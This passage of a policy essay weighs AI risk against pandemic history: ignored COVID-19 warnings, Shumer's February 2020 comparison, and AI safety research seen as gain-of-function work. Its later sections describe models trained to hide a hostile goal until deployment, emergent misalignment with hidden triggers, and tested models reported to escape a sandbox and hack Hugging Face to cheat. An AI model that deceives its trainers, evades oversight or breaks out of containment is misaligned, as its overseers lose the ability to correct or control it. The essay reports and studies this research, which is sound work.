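Most of this work would be worth doing even if Peppin and colleagues are right about AI, because a vaccine works just as well against a natural virus. The agenda therefore appeals to people who agree on little else. In 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. A RAND report in August called AI-enabled bioweapons a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk and proposed nine ways to reduce it,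 according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

### Misuse is not loss of control

The overlap covers only part of what people fear from AI. In Anthropic's five cases, people chose the goals and Claude helped with the work. A record of Claude helping with a grant application is evidence about misuse, but almost no evidence about whether an AI system would escape human control.

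News reports nevertheless conflated biological misuse with loss of human control over AI. In a single sentence, Volz described biological misuse as among the gravest concerns about a technology that even its leading architects doubt humans can fully control. WDBO presented the misuse findings alongside the resignation, two days earlier, of an Anthropic researcher who shared fears that AI could elude human control. Common Dreams quoted Greg Casar, a congressman seeking a ban on "superintelligent" AI, who said the country was relying on AI companies "to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". The report supports his complaint about voluntary safeguards, but the case for banning superintelligence also needs evidence about how such systems would behave.

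The arguments about misuse and loss of control share the premise that AI can do dangerous biology. If no model could usefully help a terrorist, a model acting on its own would have one fewer way to do harm. Evidence that models can give such help therefore lends some support to both arguments, but it doesn't show whether an AI system would ever pursue a biological attack unprompted.

The remedies also overlap only in part. A company that screens DNA orders can stop a dangerous one whether a person or an AI system placed it. Restricting the best models to vetted biologists, as Anthropic now favours for its most advanced biological capabilities, guards against human misuse but not against a model that causes harm on its own.

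Some people might come to think that AI risk is almost entirely about bioweapons, because a killer virus is easier to picture than a misaligned machine. Press coverage shows little sign of this so far. Volz writes that biological misuse has had less attention as an existential risk than cyberattacks or AI agents that defy human intentions. If people did come to think this way, a country with good vaccines and strict DNA screening might wrongly believe it had dealt with AI risk. A sceptic might also cite the trial of 153 novices as proof that AI is harmless, although it tested only whether chatbots help beginners in a laboratory.

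## Ignored warnings before COVID-19 and the claim that AI is in its February 2020

Some people argue that governments should listen to the experts who now warn about AI, because experts also warned for years of a pandemic, governments ignored them, and COVID-19 proved them right. This is called the Cassandra argument, after the prophet in Greek myth who foresaw the fall of Troy but was not believed. Some go further and say that AI today is where COVID-19 was in February 2020, a few weeks before normal life stopped.

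### What the earlier warnings predicted

The best-known warning is a short talk from March 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Gates (2015), in *Bill Gates TED Talk Transcript from 2015*, argued that if anything killed more than ten million people in the next few decades, it would more likely be a virus than a war. Ebola had killed about 10,000. It had not spread further partly because most patients were bedridden by the time they became contagious, and partly through luck. Gates pointed out that people with another virus might feel well enough to board a plane, as many people with COVID-19 later did.

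Gates's example was a virus like the 1918 flu. In the model he showed, 33.3 million people died in less than a year, Lashinsky (2015) reported the same day in *Bill Gates on a global epidemic*. Gates asked for stronger health systems in poor countries, a reserve corps of medical workers, military help with transport, research on vaccines and tests, and simulated outbreaks, which he called "germ games".

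In September 2019, about three months before the first reports of COVID-19, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* warned that a fast-moving respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. WHO and the World Bank had set up the Board, an independent panel, in 2018. The Board also reasoned from the 1918 flu, which killed as many as 50 million people, or 2.8% of the world's population. The population is now four times larger, so the same death rate would mean about 200 million deaths. The Board's lower figure therefore implies that a modern outbreak would kill a smaller share of people. At the report's launch, WHO's head called the next flu pandemic "simply a matter of when, not whether" (WHO, *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch*, 2019).

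The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) spent much of 2019 rehearsing for such a pandemic. The last exercise, in August, involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists catch a new bird flu in China and carry it around the world, and doctors detect the first US case in Chicago. The scenario included a forecast that 110 million Americans would fall ill and 586,000 would die; COVID-19 later killed more than a million Americans.

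HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists the weaknesses that officials found. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to assign tasks to other departments. The federal disaster fund would probably be unavailable, because the law did not define a flu pandemic as a major disaster. The country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and foreign suppliers would not be able to fill the gap. States did not know how to ask for supplies.

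On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation hosted Event 201, a one-day exercise about a new coronavirus that spreads from bats to pigs to people. In the scenario, 65 million people died within 18 months, a figure that Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* later judged "likely far too high". When a real coronavirus appeared in China, people asked the organisers whether they had predicted it. The Center replied in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that the exercise was not a prediction and that the organisers had explicitly told participants this.

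| Warning | Pathogen | Deaths in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, March 2015 | A virus like the 1918 flu | 33.3 million worldwide |
| HHS, August 2019 | H7N9 bird flu | 586,000 in the United States |
| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, September 2019 | A respiratory pathogen as deadly as the 1918 flu | 50 to 80 million worldwide |
| Event 201, October 2019 | A new coronavirus | 65 million worldwide |

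Those on this list correctly warned that the world would not be ready if a pandemic came. None of them forecast that one would start in 2019, and only the Event 201 organisers chose a coronavirus.

### Did governments ignore them?

Governments largely ignored the warnings. The Board reviewed the recommendations that earlier panels had made after the 2009 flu pandemic and the Ebola outbreak, and found that governments and agencies had carried out many of them poorly or not at all. It described a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend while they are frightened and stop when the fear passes. In 2018 only a third of countries had the basic capacities that the International Health Regulations require. The Trump administration did little about many of the lessons of Crimson Contagion, according to New York Times reporting relayed by HuffPost. The Democratic majority on the Senate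 Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) concluded that officials and experts had been warning about poor planning for decades.

However, some of the warnings came too late to count as ignored. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned of the outbreak in China on 30 December 2019. HHS's final report on Crimson Contagion is dated January 2020, although a draft existed in October 2019, according to the New York Times article *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, republished by Pulse Uganda. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) published the seven recommendations from Event 201 on 17 January 2020. The Board had given governments until September 2020 to meet its first targets.

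Gates's talk is a better example, because governments had almost five years to act on it, and they did act on parts of it. In 2017 several governments and foundations, including the Gates Foundation, set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases. South Korea contained a second potential outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2018. Crimson Contagion and Event 201 were the kind of germ games Gates had asked for.

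The warnings were also not fully independent of one another. The Gates Foundation helped pay for the Board's secretariat and co-hosted Event 201, and the Johns Hopkins center contributed a background paper to the Board's report. The overlap doesn't make any of the warnings wrong, but anyone who counts Gates, the Board and Event 201 as three separate warnings is counting some of the same people more than once.

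The name "Cassandra" is misleading because governments mostly believed these warnings. The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build up their defences against outbreaks, but then neglected to monitor whether they had kept the promise.

That makes COVID-19 good evidence that governments put off preparing for dangers they acknowledge. The Board's report is a reason to expect slow preparation even if the world agrees that AI could cause a catastrophe. COVID-19 is much weaker evidence that a danger is real when experts still disagree about it, as they do about AI.

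### Gates's second warning

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, had already used COVID-19 to argue for acting early on AI. Gates gave the most famous of the earlier warnings, so he is the most natural person to make the Cassandra argument, but in 2026 other people made it instead.

Bill Gates's January letter, reprinted in Pringle (2026), *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*, linked his 2015 talk only to bioterrorism. He treated job losses as a separate challenge and did not compare them with a pandemic. GeekWire's *Bill Gates says there's no upper limit on AI* gave the letter a broader meaning, reporting that Gates had likened the situation to his warnings before COVID-19 and thought the world must act before AI's disruptions become unmanageable.

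In August, Gates published an essay of nearly 6,000 words on his website, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). The essay sounds like his 2015 talk, in which he said, "We're not ready for the next epidemic." He now wrote of AI that "right now we are not preparing for it". He expected many jobs to disappear for good, criminals with little skill to become more dangerous, and AI companions to stunt children's social development. He also noted that AI systems occasionally act in ways their designers did not intend. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, wrote that memories of COVID-19 made Gates's warning about bioterrorism "all the sharper".

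Gates's success in 2015 is a modest reason to listen to him now. He publicly described a real gap in the world's defences, but judging his record as a forecaster requires counting his misses too. He also had a century of outbreaks to reason from in 2015, and he has no such history for AI. But he has spent most of his career in software, so he is probably better qualified to judge AI than he was to judge viruses. Many people have distrusted him since COVID-19, but that doesn't affect whether he is right.

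Gates himself gave a reason to be careful with the comparison. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, the abridged version of the essay, he called analogies with past innovations misleading because "we have no experience" with a technology that people can adopt so quickly or that can think and move like a human. He meant that such analogies lead people to underestimate AI. But if the world has no experience with anything like AI, its experience of ignored pandemic warnings is also a limited guide.

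### The warnings that came to nothing

People remember the experts who warned about COVID-19 but have mostly forgotten those who warned about disasters that didn't happen. This makes warnings in general look more reliable than they are.

In 1976 a new swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The US government feared a repeat of the 1918 flu pandemic and set out to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme. The pandemic never came, and a small number of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis.

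The alarm over H1N1 flu in 2009 was partly justified, because the virus did cause a pandemic. It was much milder than officials had feared, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating, but the Board still put the pandemic's cost at $45 billion to $55 billion.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a warning should change anyone's mind. The answer depends on how likely the disaster seemed beforehand, how often experts warn of disasters that do happen, and how often they warn of disasters that don't. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of the hazards people discuss turn into disasters. Experts warn in 90% of the cases where disaster follows and in 20% of the cases where it doesn't. Among 1,000 hazards, the numbers would be:

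| | Experts warn | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster follows | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No disaster | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 214 | 786 | 1,000 |

Historians who studied the 20 disasters would find that experts had warned of 18 of them, and might conclude that the world should always listen to its Cassandras. But of the 214 warnings, only 18 came true, or about 8%. In symbols, with D for disaster and W for warning:

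P(D | W) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.214 ≈ 0.084

The warning is still useful, since it raises the estimated chance of disaster from 2% to about 8%. Its value depends mostly on how rarely experts raise false alarms. If they warned in only 2% of the harmless cases instead of 20%, a warning would raise the estimate to 48%. If they warned as often about harmless hazards as about real ones, the estimate would stay at 2%.

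For the same reason, a warning gains little credibility when people dismiss it. People dismissed some of the experts who turned out to be right, but they also dismiss most cranks.

### When an 8% chance is enough

A warning that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. People buy fire insurance even though a fire is much less likely than a disaster with an 8.4% chance of happening. At that probability, if prevention always works, it is worth paying for when the loss would be more than about twelve times the cost.

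The pandemic warnings passed this test easily. HHS wanted more than $10 billion as soon as anyone identified a new pandemic strain. The World Bank estimated that a pandemic like that of 1918 would cost the world economy $3 trillion, 300 times as much. That margin is wide enough to allow for the losses that would fall outside the United States and those that no amount of money would have prevented.

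The answer for AI depends on the action. Monitoring powerful models or making developers report accidents would be a small burden, so a small chance of catastrophe could justify either. Halting development altogether would mean giving up or delaying whatever medicines and other benefits AI would have produced, so the same 8% chance that might justify monitoring or reporting might not justify a halt.

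The assumption that prevention works also matters. If a measure only halves the chance of disaster, the loss has to be about 24 times the cost to justify it. Public-health officials know that vaccines and isolation work against many diseases, though the countries that experts had ranked as best prepared did not reliably fare best against COVID-19. Researchers still disagree about which measures would work at all against loss of control over AI. Measures can also cause harm, as the 1976 vaccine did.

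Human extinction would be so large a loss that even a minute chance of it can appear to justify almost any expense. Someone who applied this reasoning to every imaginable route to extinction would soon run out of money. The calculation therefore needs a probability that people have some independent reason to believe, and pandemics and AI differ most on this point.

Before COVID-19, flu had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, or about one every 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any given decade is about one in three. If an expert then warns of a pandemic in the next ten years, with the same 90% and 20% as before, the chance rises to about 69%. These figures cover pandemics of any severity, and most were far milder than 1918, but pandemics were frequent enough that the head of WHO could say "when, not whether" with little risk of being wrong.

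AI catastrophe has no such record, so the 2% in the example is only a guess. Someone who starts from 0.01% would reach about 0.045% after the same warning, and the loss would then have to be about 2,200 times the cost. The Cassandra argument therefore cannot settle the disagreement about AI risk, because people who start with very different probabilities will still be far apart after hearing the same warning.

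The lack of precedent for an AI catastrophe doesn't make the risk small. Nobody in 1944 could have calculated the danger of nuclear war from past nuclear wars, but the physicists who worried about it had good reasons that other people could examine. With a new danger, the reasons behind a warning matter much more than the fact that experts have issued one. For AI, those reasons have to come from evidence about what the systems can do and how they behave, which COVID-19 doesn't provide.

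### "Think back to February 2020"

The most widely read comparison between AI and the start of COVID-19 is an essay by Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing tool. He posted it on X in February 2026, and Fortune published a shorter version on 11 February. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) first asked readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. Then, "over the course of about three weeks, the entire world changed." He thought AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19.

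om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* says that the post had more than 75 million views by 12 February and that surely very few viewers had read it to the end.

The Fortune version of Shumer's essay was about work. Shumer wrote that he no longer did the technical part of his job. He described an app in plain English, left the computer for four hours and came back to a finished product, which the AI had tested by clicking through it. He expected the same to happen in law, finance, medicine, accounting and other professions within one to five years. He cited Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in that time. Shumer thought AI might be capable of "massive disruption" by the end of 2026, though the effects would take longer to reach the whole economy.

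Shumer did not argue in that version that AI might kill anyone or escape human control, so the essay gives little support to warnings of AI catastrophe, even if all of it is true. A person could agree with him about job losses and dismiss the risk of extinction, or the reverse.

Critics also pointed to Shumer's record. In 2024 he released an AI model that he called the best open-source model in the world. Independent researchers could not reproduce the results, and the model appeared to be a wrapper around Anthropic's Claude. Shumer apologised and said he had got ahead of himself. The critics were right to raise this, because his main evidence in 2026 was his own experience, which readers had to take on trust. But his record does not rebut the evidence that other people have collected.

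### Three weeks or 28 months

The comparison with February 2020 is mainly about how quickly a little-noticed virus can become a crisis. Early in the pandemic, COVID-19 cases doubled every three days in some badly hit places. At that rate, 100 cases become 12,800 after three weeks, or seven doublings.

AI capabilities are also growing quickly, but on a longer timescale. One common measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. If that length doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, a 128-fold increase would take 28 months, compared with three weeks for COVID-19 in early 2020. If models could complete one-hour tasks in February 2026, they would be able to complete 128-hour tasks, or about three weeks of full-time work, in June 2028.

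Growth in task length is also a poorer guide to harm than growth in infections. If 128 times as many people catch a virus, roughly 128 times as many will die of it a few weeks later, or more if the hospitals are full. No such ratio connects task length with harm. A model that can work for three weeks instead of an hour might put nobody out of a job if a person still has to check everything it does. Or the job losses might come all at once, when the model becomes reliable enough for employers to stop checking.

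### Coogan's objection and the best reply to it

John Coogan, who hosts the technology show TBPN, replied in *AI Is Not Covid* on the day Fortune published the essay, and he had Shumer on the show to discuss it. He agreed that people outside the technology industry should hear about recent progress, but he hated the comparison. COVID-19 cases followed a logistic curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect. He thought AI had far more room to grow, because it uses only a tiny fraction of the energy that humanity might harness. But he expected its effects on society to arrive as a series of smaller curves, separated by bottlenecks that would give people time to adjust.

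He is right about the mathematics. If cases doubled every three days, one case would grow to more than the world's population in 99 days, so the growth had to slow. But this is a weak objection to Shumer, because exponential and logistic curves look almost the same in the early stage, which is where the pandemic was in February 2020, and the later slowdown did not help the people who fell ill in March.

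Coogan's point about bottlenecks is stronger. He gives the examples of two friends, a surgeon whose patients will still want him to operate and a teacher who works with children whose parents are not ready to leave them with a robot. Anyone could catch COVID-19, so it made sense to warn everyone, but AI that is mostly good at writing software will change some jobs long before others. A commenter on his column went further and called AI "reverse COVID", because people in hands-on, face-to-face work have the least to worry about.

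The best defense of Shumer is Hendrycks's argument that urgency depends on how long people need to respond. In 2020 a government could close schools within days and still act too late if cases were doubling every three days. Gates thinks the institutions to manage AI will take years to build. If he is right, 28 months could leave as little room for delay as three weeks did in 2020. Legislators would then have a reason to start work now, but this version of the comparison is much less dramatic, since it gives ordinary readers no reason to expect a different world next month.

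### Is AI something to wait out?

Nine days after Shumer's essay, Fortune published a reply that borrowed its title, *Something big is happening in AI* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026). Chilson and Frazier, who both have posts at the Abundance Institute and want fewer legal restrictions on AI, objected to the fear the essay would cause as much as to its forecast. They wrote that opening with a pandemic that killed millions will frighten readers, whatever the intent, and noted that Shumer had since said he did not mean to scare people. They argued that AI is an opportunity, not an epidemic "that we need to hunker down and wait out", and that frightened voters are already pushing legislators to restrict it.

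They were unfair to Shumer in one respect. He did tell readers to build up savings, but he spent much of the essay urging them to pay for the best AI model and experiment with it for an hour a day. That advice exposes a flaw in his comparison that they could have emphasized more. People are told to stay away from a virus because it harms almost everyone who encounters it, whereas AI is useful to many of the people it threatens, and someone who avoids it may be worse off.

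Chilson and Frazier's complaint about fear is less convincing, because a frightening comparison can still be accurate, and more fear would have done some good in February 2020. They are more convincing when they say that some of the panicked behaviour of 2020 was a poor response even to a real pandemic. If so, people who treat AI as a new COVID-19 might repeat those mistakes as well as act with the same urgency.

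### Since February 2026

Taken literally, the comparison has already failed. Nothing resembling March 2020 happened in early March, three weeks after the essay. At the end of August, Gates, who is not complacent about AI, wrote that white-collar jobs were "already being hit modestly". Employment had fallen significantly among young workers in the jobs most vulnerable to AI, but not among their older colleagues. He urged leaders to act "before unemployment rises sharply", which means he thought it had not yet done so.

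In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of a closed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. People who worry about losing control of AI can fairly cite this incident, but it doesn't show that Shumer was right about the jobs of lawyers and accountants.

Shumer never said that AI would need only three weeks, though, and the dates he did give have not passed. One is the end of 2026, and the one to five years he gave for the professions run until 2031. The fall in young people's employment roughly fits the beginning of his forecast, but it would also fit a much smaller change in which companies use AI for junior work and keep everyone else.

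Gates pointed out in January that when people in the industry predict human-level AI or humanoid robots by a certain date and the date passes, the public concludes that the technology will never arrive. Someone who read in February that AI was about to change everything as fast as COVID-19 did, and who was still going to the same office in October, has some reason to ignore the next warning.

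## Frontier AI development described as gain-of-function research

Some critics describe the training of every powerful AI model as gain-of-function research, the kind of experiment that makes a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. Other writers use the term only for a small part of AI safety research, in which people make a model misbehave on purpose. Both uses suggest a policy of restricting the work. The US government has debated gain-of-function experiments on pathogens for more than a decade, and in July 2026 it barred federal funding for the most dangerous of them.

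### From two flu papers to a funding ban

The dispute started in 2011, before the two H5N1 bird-flu papers appeared. H5N1 kills about half of the people known to have caught it, but it has infected only about a thousand people in two decades. According to The New Atlantis, the main fear was that the papers would give bad actors a blueprint for a weapon. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, at first recommended unanimously that the journals leave out the exact mutations. It then changed its mind, citing the benefits to science and public health, and both papers came out in 2012. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had supported both experiments, and its head and the head of its infectious-disease institute backed publication.

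Officials have rewritten the rules several times since. In 2012 they began reviewing federally funded work on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. In October 2014 they stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals. That pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals one at a time. The Biden administration combined the rules into a single policy in May 2024, but had barely begun to apply them when Donald Trump won the presidency again. In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and told the White House science office to write a new policy.

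That office approved the new policy on 20 July 2026. The policy's text supports neither of two contradictory descriptions of it. The headline of VOA's *U.S. Ends Gain of Function Research*, a US government editorial, suggests that all such research has stopped, while Renz claimed in *Gain-of-Function Is Back* that the government had built a licensing system to keep it going.

The policy is a set of executive-branch funding rules, not an act of Congress. It bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research but not for the harmless, routine kind. Research that might produce one of the seven dangerous outcomes can still be funded if an independent panel first finds that it doesn't meet the definition of dangerous. Researchers must show how they will change the experiment to keep it from becoming dangerous, and the U.S. Government specifies that this is "not a plan on how to allow" such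 work. Renz wrongly treats the review as a licence for dangerous work.

Privately funded research is the bigger gap in the policy. The drafters acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) repeated this in mid-November. An institution that takes federal grants must report any such research it does with private funding, and it can lose its grants for up to five years if it breaks the rules. The government only encourages institutions without federal grants to set up similar oversight. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research, but that is true only of research that depends on federal money.

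### Every training run as an experiment

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's earlier pause letter, says that society has "hit pause" on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects. A footnote lists human cloning, changes to inherited human genes, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples. The letter cites gain-of-function research as a precedent for restraint and does not claim that training a model is like altering a virus. The precedent was weaker than the footnote suggests, because the US had lifted its pause on gain-of-function research more than five years before the letter.

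Joe Borelli directly compared frontier AI development to gain-of-function research in *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, published in the Washington Examiner in August 2026. That autumn, the virologist Wain-Hobson compared the industry's resistance to critics of AI with the resistance he had met from scientific institutions.

The case for the comparison is that AI developers add abilities to a system without knowing which ones it will gain. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, describes models acquiring skills that nobody deliberately taught them, sometimes in sudden jumps as developers spend more on training. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that developers could produce a model skilled in deception, cyberattacks or weapons design "without actively seeking these capabilities".

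AI companies can object that they are trying to build a useful product, whereas the flu researchers were trying to make a virus spread. The difference matters for blame, but it would not exempt a virologist from the US policy, which also covers research with "a substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome, whether or not anyone intends it. AI companies can hardly call the risk negligible when they have published plans for it. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes several of these plans. Google's 2024 plan covers a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself. Amazon's covers AI that automates AI research and so speeds up the development of weapons.

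If a government applied the same rule to AI, training a new frontier model would probably count as "potential" gain-of-function research, which the policy allows after independent review. Taken literally, then, the comparison supports outside review before training, not a ban. But the reviewers would have to be satisfied that the dangerous abilities would not appear, and nobody can currently promise that about a model that doesn't exist yet. A rule that only filters experiments in virology might therefore stop frontier AI development altogether. Reviewers could instead test the model after training but before release, but then the dangerous model would already exist, and thieves could steal it.

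Timing would also be a problem. The US panel should normally answer within 90 days, which is a short wait in virology but long enough for a competing AI developer to release a better model.

### Making a model misbehave on purpose

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the term "AI gain-of-function research" more narrowly, for work that deliberately explores how destructive a system could be. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such work can teach useful lessons, but they warn that it could uncover abilities much worse than expected. They say it may be prudent only with strict safety procedures, oversight and care over what researchers publish.

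Two kinds of safety research might fit this description. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something seriously harmful. "Model organisms" of misalignment are models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as a habit of deceiving people, in order to study it. The name comes from biology, where scientists use fruit flies and mice to learn about processes they can't easily study in people.

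The gain-of-function label doesn't fit most evaluations well, because they don't give the model a new ability. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a typical stress test, in which researchers give a model a goal and some tools, then threaten to shut it down or leave it a way to evade oversight. They are checking what the model already does, much as a virologist might test a sample from a sick bird. The label fits better when evaluators first remove a model's safeguards or train it further to find the limit of what it can do.

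A test can cause an accident even if it gives a model no new capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills. Anyone who worries about gain-of-function research because of accidents therefore has reason to worry about AI evaluations too, whether or not they are called gain-of-function research.

Model organisms are a much closer match to gain-of-function research. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal from researchers at Anthropic, describes one possible experiment. Researchers instruct a model to tell users that it hates them, and they label each conversation as either training or deployment. They then train the model in the usual way, rewarding helpful, harmless and honest-looking answers, while it reasons in a private scratchpad hidden from the reward process. Finally, they switch the label to deployment. If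 the model turns hostile, it has kept its goal and hidden it during training, and the researchers can test which safety techniques remove the behavior.

The Anthropic researchers propose making these experiments progressively more realistic. In the least realistic, they train or instruct the model to behave badly, which shows only that the behaviour is possible. In the most realistic, the behaviour appears even though they designed the training to prevent it. This last kind of experiment would give much better evidence about the models companies sell. It would also be less like gain-of-function research, because the researchers would be finding a fault that ordinary training produces rather than adding one.

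*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that researchers may create a more dangerous model than they intended. An experiment by Jan Betley and his colleagues supports this warning, although it did no harm. They trained large models, including one that powers ChatGPT, to write computer code with security holes. The trained models then produced statements that AIs should enslave humans, although nobody had trained them to do so. Betley told Quanta Magazine (2025) that this was "a totally accidental finding".

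Under the US policy, if a federally funded experiment turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. AI laboratories could adopt a similar rule more easily than the rest of the policy, because it doesn't require anyone to predict what a model will be able to do.

### The same defence, with different evidence

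Virologists and AI safety researchers both defend their experiments by arguing that the danger may arrive whether or not they study it, so it is better to meet it first in a controlled setting. Virologists hope to learn which viruses to watch and which vaccines to prepare. The Anthropic researchers point out that a model that deceives people well would also deceive the people checking it. They therefore want to practise on models they know to be deceptive.

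Both groups also hope to persuade governments. The two H5N1 papers ended by recommending preparation for a pandemic. The Anthropic researchers want evidence strong enough to create a scientific consensus, like the one on damage to the ozone layer, in case they ever have to ask companies to stop building larger models. They say the experiments could also show that some feared failures are unlikely.

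The virologists' defence has lost support in Washington, but scientists still make it. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff wrote in the Baltimore Sun in August 2026 that detecting, preventing and treating potential pandemic diseases requires knowing how genes make microbes more or less virulent. They added that scientists have a strong personal incentive to be careful because they work in the laboratory themselves. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a public statement in which ASM, the main American society of microbiologists, warned that shutting down the policy's broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. ASM's strategy chief would have preferred more money for safe facilities and training.

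Wain-Hobson replies that Lipkin and Fischhoff are defending gain-of-function research in general, which nobody wants to stop. He asks for one example of the dangerous kind helping to develop a test, drug or vaccine. He also argues that the flu researchers could have proved their point with a harmless virus that spreads well.

AI safety researchers can give better answers to both challenges. Owain Evans, who studies models like Betley's, described one useful result to Zershaaneh Qureshi in August 2026. He and his colleagues tried common ways of repairing a misaligned model, such as mixing good examples into its training. The repaired models passed ordinary tests but often misbehaved again when a question resembled the bad training. One model, trained on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal ones, usually behaved well but became misaligned whenever someone mentioned the sea, even in an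 unrelated context. A company that relied on standard tests would have missed this fault, but it can now look for such triggers.

The AI equivalent of Wain-Hobson's harmless virus is a misaligned model too weak to do much damage. Researchers can study deception in a model that could not hide from its developers or run a serious cyberattack. But a stronger model might deceive people in a different way, so researchers may learn the least about the most dangerous systems from the safest experiments.

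Doing nothing also has different consequences in virology and AI research. A virus that nobody builds in a laboratory might never exist, although H5N1 could evolve in the same direction by itself. AI companies will almost certainly train more capable models whether or not safety researchers study how they fail. The case for studying artificial misalignment is therefore stronger than the case for enhancing a virus, but it does not justify every experiment. The Anthropic researchers eventually want to combine the separate faults into a demonstration of how an AI takeover could happen from start to finish. As they get closer to that, the safety of their experiments will depend more on containment and less on the model's weakness.

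### What a ban would have to define, and who would obey it

A ban on dangerous research needs a clear definition of the dangerous result. The US policy lists seven such results, most of them changes that a biologist can measure, such as how well a virus spreads. The policy applies only if experts expect one of these results with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but very improbable.

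AI has no definition as precise. *Unmitigated?* defines dangerous capabilities as those that could cause mass harm through deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, cyberattacks, AI development, self-proliferation or situational awareness, which is a model's understanding of its own circumstances. Some of these are matters of degree. A good teacher is persuasive, and a model that couldn't do AI research at all would be useless to many programmers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) acknowledged that it was unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Three years later, Chan and colleagues found that developers and policymakers still had no clear and consistent boundaries even for the capabilities that matter most in biology. The lack of a definition for AI may be temporary, since virologists and officials took about 15 years to reach their present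 definitions, which microbiologists still dispute.

Separating what is dangerous from what is useful could be a more lasting problem. In his August essay, Gates wrote that the positive capabilities of AI in biology "are hard to separate from the dangerous ones". Wain-Hobson answered that "the separation is simple", because what matters is what a scientist chooses to make. His argument is persuasive for viruses, since nobody who wants a vaccine needs to release a deadlier flu, but less so for AI, because a developer can't choose each use of a model in advance. A model that can find security holes helps both hackers and the engineers who have to fix them. Some abilities are easier to give up, however. Few customers need a model that can copy itself onto other people's computers, so banning that ability would remove much less that is useful than banning programming skill would.

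The benefits differ even more in size. A country that stops paying for dangerous gain-of-function research loses some knowledge about viruses, though Wain-Hobson and his opponents disagree about how much. A country that stopped all frontier AI training would give up products that millions of people already pay for, along with whatever medicines and scientific discoveries the next models would have produced. Someone who supports the virus policy because the experiments have almost no benefit cannot oppose frontier AI for the same reason, and would have to argue that the danger from AI is larger too.

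Few groups do either kind of work. The H5N1 controversy concerned two teams, and perhaps a dozen companies can train a model near the frontier. Small numbers make rules easier to enforce, but AI companies compete for customers and investors, so each has more to lose by stopping alone than a virologist does.

By contrast, almost anyone with some technical skill can make a model organism. The Anthropic researchers wrote that a new demonstration "can just take a day" with the right idea. A rule that applied only to large companies would miss many of these experiments, though it would cover those on the most powerful models.

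The two cases differ most in who funds the work. NIH supported both flu experiments, and the US could bar such work by refusing to fund it. Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so the government cannot stop its development by cutting off grants. The government could stop buying AI services from companies that break its rules, but a company with enough other customers could afford to lose the contract.

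The broad and narrow uses of the label would also lead to nearly opposite policies. A government that believed all frontier training was gain-of-function research would slow the companies and probably want more safety research. A government that banned only the deliberate creation of dangerous traits would stop much safety research and leave the companies free to train larger models. Anyone who proposes a ban on "AI gain-of-function research" therefore has to specify whether it would cover all frontier training or only the deliberate creation of dangerous traits.

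### Pausing by order and pausing by choice

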